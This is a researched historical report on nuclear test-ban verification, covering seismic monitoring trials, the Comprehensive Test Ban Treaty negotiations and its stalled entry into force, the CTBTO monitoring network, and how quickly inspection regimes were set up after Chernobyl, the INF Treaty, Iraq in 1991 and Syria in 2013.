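The first global trial, in 1984, mainly tested the exchange of these summaries. In 1987 the Group agreed to test the exchange of full recordings as well. According to the Conference on Disarmament, 34 countries took part in the second trial, from 22 April to 9 June 1991, and sent data from 60 stations on 42 days. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the data and sent back their results.

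For the third trial, the Group replaced the four centres with one in Arlington and planned for 58 main stations and 93 auxiliary ones. Full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995, a year into the treaty negotiations, according to Ringdal (1996), a Norwegian seismologist who had been the Group's scientific secretary. More than 50 countries eventually took part. The centre ran until February 2000 and listed 99,212 events in that time, more than 50 a day. It also began collecting data from sensors for sound waves and radioactive particles.

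The negotiators could therefore watch a prototype of their seismic network while they wrote the treaty. The network they chose, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, was close to the prototype.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

While official experts exchanged data, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, got instruments into the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three stations near each country's main test site.

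Scientists from three American universities set up the first station in eastern Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987). The Soviet leadership formally endorsed the agreement the same day, in a decision titled *On building seismic stations* (1986). By late October all three Kazakh stations were working. But the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the American government refused to let Soviet scientists visit the sites for the Nevada stations because the scientists did not represent their government.

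Western seismologists had previously had to study the Soviet test site from stations in countries such as Iran and India, and the seismic waves crossed geologically active regions that distorted them. The new stations were much closer, but they had no Soviet tests to record while Gorbachev's moratorium lasted. In September 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons to see how well the stations detected them. According to Johnson, the project's experiments showed that nearby stations could detect a one-kiloton nuclear explosion even if a country muffled it.

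The six scientists who proposed unstaffed seismic stations at the 1962 Pugwash conference had wanted something similar, and this time the instruments were recording within weeks. But this agreement was much easier to reach, because it did not require either government to stop testing and the Soviet Union wanted to publicize its moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

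Johnson thinks the project weakened the claim that a ban was impossible to verify. It did not persuade the weapons laboratories to accept one. Seismic data could not refute their other argument, that they had to test old warheads to keep them safe and reliable, and they came to rely more on that argument.

### The Joint Verification Experiments

The two governments were meanwhile arguing about whether the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit. The American government suspected that it had, partly because of differences in geology. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock beneath Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a smaller magnitude there. By the formula used earlier, a 150-kiloton Soviet test has a magnitude of about 6.1. A common formula for Nevada, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, would convert that magnitude to a yield of more than 450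 kilotons, so a legal test could appear to be three times the limit. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989) describes the considerable research that the 1974 treaty prompted on estimating yields.

To settle the dispute, each government let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. They lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable showed how large the explosion was. Scientists could compare this figure with the seismic magnitude to check the formula for each site.

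These Joint Verification Experiments helped the governments agree on detailed inspection rules in June 1990. The 1974 treaty entered into force that December, along with a companion treaty on civil explosions. Measurements next to a bomb can check a limit of 150 kilotons, because the tests are legal and the host can announce them, but such measurements can't help find a secret test under a total ban.

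### Three governments stop testing

The Soviet Union, France and the United States stopped testing within a year of each other, for mainly domestic reasons.

Radioactive gas escaped from two Soviet tests in Kazakhstan in February 1989. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov denounced the tests on television, and the movement he started helped force the government to cancel 11 of the 18 tests it had planned that year. Gorbachev declared a new moratorium in October 1991. President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, shortly after the Greens won almost 15 per cent of the vote in regional elections.

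The American halt mattered most because it came with a deadline. Senator Mark Hatfield and his allies attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill, and a requirement to seek a complete ban by the end of September 1996. President George Bush objected strongly, but he could not veto one clause alone. The bill also funded projects in Texas and other important states, and an election was a month away, so he signed it on 2 October 1992. Britain, which tested its bombs in Nevada, had to stop too.

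Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, although much of the defence establishment opposed this. In August, the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a treaty. China continued to test. When it exploded a bomb on 5 October 1993, VERTIC, a small British research group, published the time and location within hours, using seismic data and public satellite pictures. China first suggested the event was an earthquake, but admitted the test the next day and promised to support a ban "no later than 1996".

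### What counts as a nuclear test

Negotiations opened in January 1994. One working group dealt with verification and the other with legal questions, including what the treaty would ban. The five recognised nuclear powers bargained privately among themselves over what to ban. All five said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but each wanted to keep some activities legal. Johnson reports roughly these positions on the largest explosion the treaty should allow, measured by the equivalent weight of TNT.

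| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to allow in 1994 |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tonnes |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| China | perhaps 500 tonnes, if the others insisted on a limit |

China publicly supported a ban on every weapons test that released nuclear energy, but wanted an exception for civil explosions. The five nuclear powers could not agree on how large an explosion the treaty should allow in weapons tests, and other countries became less willing to accept any limit above zero. After the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995, the nuclear powers had less reason to offer concessions. China tested a bomb four days after the extension. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in the Pacific. The Pentagon was pressing for the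 test ban to allow explosions equivalent to up to 500 tonnes of TNT.

The French announcement set off protests around the world and boycotts of French goods in several countries. Within the American government, opponents of the 500-tonne limit gained support in August when JASON, a panel of senior scientists, reported that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep existing warheads safe. On 10 August France accepted a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, and Clinton did the same the next day. Britain followed in September. France carried out six of its eight planned tests and stopped in January 1996.

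French diplomats claim credit for the change. France's tests did help, mostly by making people angry. France itself could accept a zero limit because it was about to get the data it wanted. Clinton also made concessions at home for the decision. He promised the laboratories generous funding to maintain warheads without testing, and said he might withdraw from the treaty if they could no longer vouch for an important weapon.

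Seismology played a limited part in this decision. No distant station could detect an explosion of 1.8 kilograms, so in 1994 some governments argued that the treaty might as well allow it. In 1995 campaigners and sympathetic scientists countered that if countries could legally carry out tiny nuclear explosions at their test sites, their preparations could look much like those for a larger, illegal one. They argued that a complete ban would make any such activity suspect, even though the smallest violations would remain undetectable from a distance.

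### India blocks the text

In 1996, with the deadline close, the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, wrote a full treaty text that included his own compromises. China gave up its demand for an exception for civil explosions but wanted to make inspections harder to order. It got a rule that at least 30 of the governing council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, whereas under the chemical treaty the council has to vote to stop one. The United States agreed to the change in August, after insisting for weeks that nobody should reopen the text.

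India had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954, but now it opposed the treaty. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, which they refused to do. It also objected that the treaty could not take effect until India and other listed states had ratified it. In June it withdrew the monitoring stations it had offered to the network. At a meeting that month, the British ambassador reportedly said India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". The Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, replied that her country was no longer a colony.

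India warned on 8 August that it would block the treaty if the list stayed, and it did so later that month. The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, so it could not adopt the text or pass it on. Australia and other supporters took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough to adopt it. The Assembly did so on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and 5 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

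### How much time the experts saved

The technical part of the treaty was easier to negotiate than the rest. Johnson writes that by mid-1994 there was growing agreement on the monitoring technologies but little on what to ban, who would run the organisation or how long the treaty would last. Ringdal says seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four main technologies, largely because of the Group's work.

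Without that work, negotiators might not have been able to finish a treaty with a detailed monitoring system by the September 1996 deadline. The Group needed three and a half years to get from the end of its second trial to the start of its third, even though it already had experienced people and most of a design. Its work may have saved the negotiators a year or two, perhaps more, though this is a guess.

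However, the negotiators also wrote networks for detecting radioactive particles, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air into the treaty, although no comparable group had spent twenty years on any of them. They could borrow the seismologists' plans for communications and a shared data centre, which must have helped, and they could leave much of the engineering until after signature. Negotiators can include a network that hasn't been fully tested in a treaty, as long as governments are willing to wait for it to work.

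Better preparation would not have made the talks much shorter either. France wanted no major decisions before its election in May 1995. China said it would be ready in 1996, and its diplomats often complained of being rushed. When the first chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, tried to produce a clean draft in the summer of 1994, France threatened to leave the talks, and he had to settle for a 93-page collection of rival proposals.

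The Group's twenty years also overstate how much work the network needed. By August 1994 it had held 39 sessions, most of them lasting a week or two, so its members had met for perhaps a year in total. They did much more work between sessions, but they were in no hurry, and some of their early designs went out of date as satellite links replaced the telex. A full-time team with modern equipment could presumably have done the work much faster.

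The experts could not resolve the disputes that came closest to sinking the treaty. For France the question was how many more tests it needed, and for China it was how many votes should be enough to send inspectors. Better seismometers could not settle either question. India had sent an expert to the Group's first session in 1976 and understood the network well, but in 1996 it objected to the nuclear powers keeping their weapons and to a treaty that could not take effect without its ratification.

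## 1996 to 2026: a test ban treaty not in force and a monitoring system already running

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed it that day. It can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. In November 2026, 35 of them had ratified it, the same number as at the end of 2008. Governments have built most of the treaty's monitoring network, which has more than 300 working facilities. The network can show that something has exploded underground, but nobody has the right to send inspectors to the site.

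### Eight countries in a list of 44

Negotiators paid little attention to the entry-into-force threshold until 1996. Johnson thinks they wrongly expected to settle it easily at the end of the talks because that had happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Most governments wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications from any countries, as under the chemical treaty. Britain, Russia and China insisted that it should not take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-capable states that had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a set number would not guarantee the participation of any of the countries that mattered.

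These governments had different motives. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor, and Russia probably wanted to make sure the treaty bound China. Egypt supported them because it wanted the treaty to bind Israel. British officials seem to have thought that Pakistan would sign once it knew the treaty could not bind it before India, and that India would then be isolated and give way, but neither country signed.

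In March 1996 British diplomats suggested a formula that covered only these three states and the five recognised nuclear powers, which dismayed many delegations. Japan and South Africa feared it would make the three look like legitimate nuclear powers. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, did not want to be singled out. The negotiators therefore needed a longer list, based on a more neutral criterion, that would still include all eight.

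Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, first proposed requiring ratification by the 37 states that would host a primary seismic station or a laboratory for the monitoring network. He later said he had meant this as a placeholder to push governments towards a compromise. But Russia, China and Pakistan endorsed it immediately, and India withdrew its stations in protest. On 28 June Ramaker replaced it with the list of 44 states.

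India saw the list as coercion. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said no sovereign state had ever been required to sign a treaty against its will under implied threats. Ramaker put on record that the list did not oblige India to join. But it meant others could blame India if the treaty never took effect. George Perkovich, an American expert on Indian nuclear policy, had warned in early June that making India's consent essential would turn the treaty into a political cause there. His warning may have come too late, since many diplomats thought India had already decided to reject the treaty.

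Governments proposed several other thresholds during the talks. This table compares them with the ratifications of November 2026.

| Threshold | Who proposed it | Met by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 states | Japan | Yes |
| 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 65 states | India, in August 1996 | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden | No, three of the five are missing |
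| The five, plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain, informally | No, six of the eight are missing |
| 44 listed states | Ramaker | No, nine are missing |

If the threshold had named only the five nuclear powers, the treaty would still lack ratifications from the United States, Russia and China, so the length of the list was not the main problem. To be in force by now, the treaty would have needed either a threshold that named no country or a way to take effect without every country on the list.

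Negotiators considered several ways around the ratification threshold. The United States suggested letting the states that had ratified hold a conference to waive the rest of the threshold, but only after all five nuclear powers had ratified. Australia wanted each state to be able to waive the list for itself. On 20 June Ramaker proposed that, after five years and 180 days, ratification by 75 states should be enough. Any of those states could ask for a conference, where a two-thirds majority could still bring the treaty into force. Under his plan the treaty could have taken effect in March 2002, and enough states had probably ratified by then. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected his plan.

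At the end of June, after President Clinton had spoken to Prime Minister John Major, the British government told Weston to be more flexible, but by then the text was nearly final. The only idea that survived was Canada's, for conferences at which governments discuss how to speed up ratification. These conferences have been held about every two years since 1999 and cannot change the threshold. In a 2025 declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters of the treaty regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the listed states.

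### From 35 ratifications to 36 and back

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The treaty could not take effect before September 1998, so no threshold for entry into force could have prevented these tests.

Britain and France ratified together that year. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Opponents said that other countries could cheat without detection and that the United States might need tests to maintain its own weapons. Johnson mainly blames hostility between Clinton and the Republicans who controlled the Senate, and says Clinton's administration had done too little to make the case for the treaty. But approval needed two thirds of the votes, and the treaty fell 18 short. Better preparation might not have closed that gap.

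The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention five days before the treaty was due to take effect with or without the United States. Senators had no such deadline for the test ban, which could not take effect until the United States ratified it.

Russia ratified in 2000. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty, and his government boycotted the conferences on ratification. China had signed in 1996, but for years its diplomats said that its legislature was still considering ratification. Johnson suspects that China was waiting for the United States, and perhaps for India. President Obama supported the treaty but never brought it to another Senate vote. According to the U.S. State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), Indonesia's ratification raised the number of listed states that had ratified to 36.

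In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, citing the American failure to ratify. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, according to the text quoted in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). Russia continued to cooperate with the monitoring network, and the last of Russia's 32 facilities came into service in December 2023.

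By November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Tonga was the most recent, in July. To enter into force, the treaty still needs ratification by Russia, by the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed it, and by India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not.

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses how unclear this order was. The Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, so some people thought Trump meant missiles. A year later the American government had still not said whether it would resume nuclear explosions (Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında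 patlattılar*). Russia has said it will test if the United States does (Kommersant, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*). Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow too and to use the chance to catch up with American knowledge.

### Building 337 facilities

The signatories created a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Its staff started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the network at the end of 2025 and counts a facility as certified once it meets all the technical requirements.

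| Type of facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, to help analyse an event | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Radioactive material in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
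| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The commission had completed about 60 per cent of the network by October 2006, nine and a half years after its staff started work. By the end of 2025 it had certified 91 per cent. Only one station, in China, received its first certification that year. Five more were still in contract negotiations, and work on thirteen had not started.

Some of the delay is practical, because many sites are remote, and some is political, as when India withdrew its stations. The treaty requires the network to be ready when the treaty enters into force, but nobody knows when that will be, so governments have had little reason to hurry with the last few stations.

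The commission has cost roughly 130 million dollars a year recently, which seems comparable to the yearly cost of IAEA safeguards. Governments have spent perhaps a billion dollars on the network so far. The member states decided in 2025 not to increase the budget for 2026 and 2027, even to cover inflation. Some of the equipment is already past its useful life, and more than 130 stations needed maintenance or other technical help in 2025.

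The commission also depends on the goodwill of the 89 countries where the stations are. Each should have an agreement with it on matters such as importing equipment duty-free. Fifty have signed one, and 42 of these agreements are in force.

Governments have found other uses for the data. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, they let the commission send its readings to tsunami warning centres. This gives some countries a reason to pay for the network whatever happens to the treaty.

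### What the network detected in North Korea

On 9 October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. More than twenty stations recorded it, and signatories received an automatic estimate of its time, place and size within two hours. The commission's analysts later narrowed the location to about 880 square kilometres.

Estimates of the explosion's magnitude ranged from 3.58 to 4.2. By the formula for eastern Kazakhstan used earlier, the yield would be roughly 70 to 460 tonnes of TNT, though this is only a rough guide because the rock in North Korea is different. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about four kilotons, which would have produced a magnitude of about 4.9, so the bomb probably failed to work as intended.

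Seismic waves alone could not prove that the explosion was nuclear, because a few hundred tonnes of buried chemical explosive could produce similar waves. The proof came two weeks later, when a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear fission produces. Only about a sixth of the gas was left by then, because half of it decays every five days or so. Analysts used weather models to trace it back to North Korea. The commission was still testing its gas detectors and had only ten in place.

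The network was designed to detect explosions of one kiloton. It detected a very small nuclear explosion ten years after the treaty opened for signature, and twelve years and nine months after formal negotiations began.

North Korea tested five more times, most recently in September 2017, and the network recorded all five tests. The last had a magnitude of about 6.1, which by the same formula suggests around 160 kilotons. The network could clearly link radioactive gas to only one of the five, the 2013 test, and only after nearly two months.

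These results show how sensitive the network is, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch a country trying to hide a test. North Korea announced its first test six days in advance and wanted the world to know that it had the bomb.

### Explosions too small to detect

In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, a November 2026 interview with Chernenko, Robert Floyd, the head of the commission's staff, said the network could now detect an explosion of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world. It can detect much smaller explosions where coverage is good. An American review in the early 2000s concluded that it could detect ten tonnes or less at Russia's Arctic test site. But the treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and Floyd accepts that the network will never detect the very smallest.

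A country could also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The Americans reduced the seismic signal 70-fold this way in 1966, and the same reduction would make a 35-kiloton explosion look like a 500-tonne one. But the country would have to dig an enormous hole without anyone noticing, so the largest test it could realistically hide is probably far smaller than 35 kilotons.

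The United States has accused China of secret nuclear testing, which China denies. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American scientists have set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect the kind of muffled test that China allegedly carries out. Türkiye Gazetesi reported that they used a large cavity about 300 metres down. Better data may help analysts, but small muffled explosions may still be disputed.

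### Inspections that exist only as exercises

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such arguments. A team of up to 40 inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, enough to cover the whole area that analysts identified in North Korea in 2006. They would look for radioactive gas, aftershocks and signs of drilling. But no inspection can take place until the treaty is in force.

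The commission has prepared for inspections by drafting a manual, training inspectors and holding exercises. In September 2008 it sent 40 inspectors and about 50 tonnes of equipment to the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan for four weeks. They had to investigate a magnitude 4 event in an imaginary country called Arcania, whose government claimed the event was an earthquake. The area contained boreholes from real Soviet tests and places that Arcania said were military secrets. According to Johnson, the exercise showed what training and equipment the inspectors lacked and which parts of their schedule were realistic, and the commission revised its plans and manual as a result.

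It held a second large exercise in Jordan in 2014 and a third in Namibia in November 2026. About 250 experts took part in the third, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Money and politics have slowed this work. The Bush administration withheld part of its contribution for several years because it did not want to pay for preparing inspections.

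Such exercises can show whether inspectors know how to find evidence, but not whether a government that had carried out a secret test would let them in, because every host has volunteered.

### Bringing the treaty into force provisionally

Governments could also apply the test ban provisionally among themselves, as they have done with cocoa agreements. Austria suggested in 1995 that the treaty explicitly allow this. The United States objected that a treaty applied provisionally would lack the legal force to deal with a suspected violation or to make an unwilling country accept inspectors. The final text neither mentions nor forbids provisional application.

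Johnson proposed in 2009 that the states that had ratified could hold a conference and adopt a short protocol that would apply every part of the treaty except the list of 44 states. The protocol would cover all states that had ratified unless they opted out, and signatories that had not ratified could opt in. The arrangement would end when the treaty entered into force.

She meant this as a last resort, for when only one or two of the 44 states were still refusing. With nine missing, it would achieve much less, because the only nuclear-armed states covered automatically would be Britain and France, and nobody suspects either of secret tests. The protocol could give the organisation a firmer legal basis and allow inspections in the countries that accepted it. But the United States, Russia and China would each have to opt in before it could help resolve suspicions about them.

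### Was the threshold a mistake?

Critics of the threshold can point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect without France and China and drew both in later. A test ban with a lower threshold could have put similar pressure on the countries outside it. It could also have given the organisation a permanent legal basis and made it harder for Russia to leave.

Such a treaty was possible in 1996 only if Russia and China would have accepted it. Johnson cites a former American official who recalled Russia privately suggesting that, if the Geneva talks failed, the five nuclear powers could sign the treaty among themselves and open it to others later. If this is accurate, Russia did not regard ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan as essential. The Chinese ambassador told Johnson that including the three was very important, but he never called it a condition for signing, which he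 did call his demands on inspections. This evidence is fairly thin, and Johnson clearly wanted a lower threshold, but it suggests that Ramaker may have given way too soon.

People who think the treaty has largely worked can point to the drop in nuclear tests. Governments carried out more than 2,000 before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty, carried out all the confirmed tests in the later period. Nobody has proved that any country tested after signing.

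The treaty doesn't fully explain the decline in nuclear testing, because the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing before the negotiations began. They had enough data from earlier tests to maintain their weapons by other means, and they have had less to gain from testing than newer nuclear powers. The treaty probably made the most difference to China. Some negotiators had feared that China would continue testing until the treaty took effect, but China announced a halt in July 1996, two months before signing.

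A lower threshold for entry into force would probably have been better, but it would have changed less than its supporters hope. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years even though it is in force. If the test ban had taken effect in 2002 without China, inspectors would still have no right to visit the Chinese test site.

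## 1986 to 2013: agreements and inspectorates set up within weeks or months

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs after thirty years, but governments have sometimes finished an agreement or sent inspectors within months. They adopted two conventions five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. In 1988 American inspectors began visiting Soviet missile bases less than seven months after the two countries signed a treaty. Inspectors reached Iraq in 1991 about six weeks after a Security Council resolution, and Syria in 2013 about six weeks after a chemical attack.

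A few cases picked for their speed can show what governments already had when they started and what they left out to finish quickly, but not how often governments move this fast.

### Two conventions after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after Sweden had detected the fallout. On 21 May the IAEA's Board decided to have government experts draft two conventions, one on reporting accidents and one on helping countries deal with them. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed both texts by 15 August. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted them on 26 September. The reporting convention entered into force on 27 October, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

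The experts could work this quickly because much of the thinking had already been done. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces this work to 1959, when the IAEA first planned how to help members after an accident. The agency circulated model agreements on emergency help in 1967. In 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on mutual assistance and on which accidents countries should report, and in 1986 its staff gave the experts draft conventions to start from.

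The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records the experts' last session, where the American delegate said that his government had proposed such an agreement in 1981 but that other countries had not been ready for one until the last few months. The Chernobyl accident made them willing to turn voluntary guidelines into binding conventions.

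It also made them willing to compromise. Many delegations wanted countries to report accidents involving nuclear weapons as well as reactors. Until the day before the last session, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons. The chairman then found wording that everyone could accept, which said that states "may" report other accidents. Italy still reserved its position because it thought the duty to report was too narrow.

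Both conventions require little of their members. A country that has an accident must promptly tell the IAEA and any state that the radiation might affect, but only if the release could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state. The convention does not define this phrase, as several delegates complained. A country that receives a request for help need only decide promptly whether to give it, and on what terms. Neither convention provides for inspections.

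The reporting convention also needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and they could give it by signing, without a separate ratification. Three did so on the first day, and the convention entered into force a month later. As with the 1956 convention on slavery, states had little to lose by being bound early.

Governments moved much more slowly on the harder questions that Chernobyl raised. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the existing treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents, so foreign victims could not use them to claim for their losses. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), negotiations to improve the compensation treaties ran from 1988 to 2004. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants did not open for signature until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. Counting from the accident, the agreement on reporting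 took five months, the one on plant safety took eight years, and the compensation talks ended after eighteen years.

### An inspection agency built before the vote

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. No disaster prompted it. Talks opened in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and talks did not resume until March 1985. The two sides signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, just over six years after talks began.

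As with chemical weapons, the Soviet Union changed its position on inspection under Mikhail Gorbachev. Egel and Vaynman (2021) explain in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that earlier Soviet leaders had feared military spying and the effect of openness on their authority at home. By the mid-1980s the leadership thought it needed less secrecy, which helped it accept foreign inspectors.

The United States had no agency to carry out the inspections, so it built one while the Senate was still considering the treaty. A chronology published by the Federation of American Scientists gives these dates:

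| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 1987 | A military task force starts designing an inspection agency |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |
| 26 January 1988 | The Defense Department creates the On-Site Inspection Agency |
| 8 February 1988 | The first 40 staff arrive |
| 15 April 1988 | Full-scale practice inspections begin at American bases |
| 27 May 1988 | The Senate approves the treaty by 93 votes to 5 |
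| 1 June 1988 | The treaty enters into force |
| 1 July 1988 | American inspectors arrive in Moscow |
| 29 August 1988 | Both sides finish their initial inspections, 133 by the United States and 31 by the Soviet Union |

The agency carried out its first inspection just over five months after it was created. It recruited quickly by taking people from the armed forces. Harahan writes in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the officers had been military attachés or specialists in weapons or foreign regions, while sergeants and other non-commissioned officers served as translators.

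The inspectors' task was also fairly simple. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and teams of up to ten people visited the sites to check the numbers. The missiles were large and had no civilian use. The inspectors could not search places that were not on the list. The treaty left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and it let each side keep the nuclear material from its warheads.

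Even so, the two governments were still arguing about how inspections would work in May 1988, and their foreign ministers had to settle the main points at a special meeting. Some equipment took much longer to put in place than the staff. Inspectors had the right to watch the gates of one missile factory in each country continuously, and Americans began monitoring the factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, in July 1988. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, about thirty of them lived beside it for thirteen years. The X-ray machine for looking inside missile containers did not start working there until March 1990.

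### Six people and an empty office

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which offered Iraq a formal ceasefire only if it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq accepted three days later, and no country had to ratify the resolution.

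The Council gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and created a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes how the IAEA started. Thorne led one of the later inspections, so he may be inclined to praise the agency. On 15 April the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, set up an "Action Team" of six people, two of them clerical staff, and gave them an empty office. They assembled a first inspection team of 35, mostly by borrowing people. The IAEA's safeguards department supplied experienced inspectors, governments lent experts on uranium enrichment and weapons, and the UN sent armed guards from New York. The team flew to Baghdad on 14 May.

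UNSCOM had to bring together people who had not worked together before. The dates in its *Chronology of Main Events* allow a rough comparison of how long each kind of inspection took to begin.

| Subject | First inspection | Days after the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 14 May | 41 |
| Chemical weapons | 9 June | 67 |
| Missiles | 30 June | 88 |
| Biological weapons | by 2 August | about 120 |

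Thorne attributes the difference to the IAEA inspectors' experience of working together in an established organisation. That is plausible, but UNSCOM also had to prepare for three kinds of inspection at once. Even the slowest of these teams arrived within four months, although there was no international inspectorate for biological weapons to draw on.

The first nuclear team arrived quickly but found little. At the Tuwaitha research centre, bombing had wrecked the buildings and someone had removed the equipment. At Tarmiya, inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than a transformer factory would need, but they could not yet explain it.

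The inspectors made their breakthrough on the second visit, in late June, after governments had supplied much better intelligence. Guards at a military camp kept them out, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, as pressure for tougher sanctions grew.

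The IAEA uncovered in about three months what its ordinary safeguards had missed for years. The Security Council had authorized it to go anywhere, and governments were willing to tell it where to look. The inspections also took far more work than anyone had planned. By October the IAEA had sent six teams and used over 2,000 person-days on inspections, as Blix told the Security Council (IAEA, 1991). The United Nations had expected to finish disarming Iraq quickly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections 1991-1998*. But Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and they left in 1998 with the work unfinished.

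### Damascus in 41 days

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Reuters' *Timeline of investigations into Syria's chemical weapons* (2017) records that a UN mission confirmed the use of sarin. The Syrian government denied responsibility. The United States threatened air strikes, and on 14 September it agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

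Syria gave the OPCW a first account of its weapons on 19 September. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set a mid-2014 deadline for destroying them, and the Security Council endorsed the plan. The OPCW (2013) announced that 19 of its inspectors and 14 UN staff had reached Damascus on 1 October, 41 days after the attack. Work on destroying production equipment began on 6 October.

The convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, 2013). Inspectors could start before then because Syria had agreed to apply the convention provisionally.

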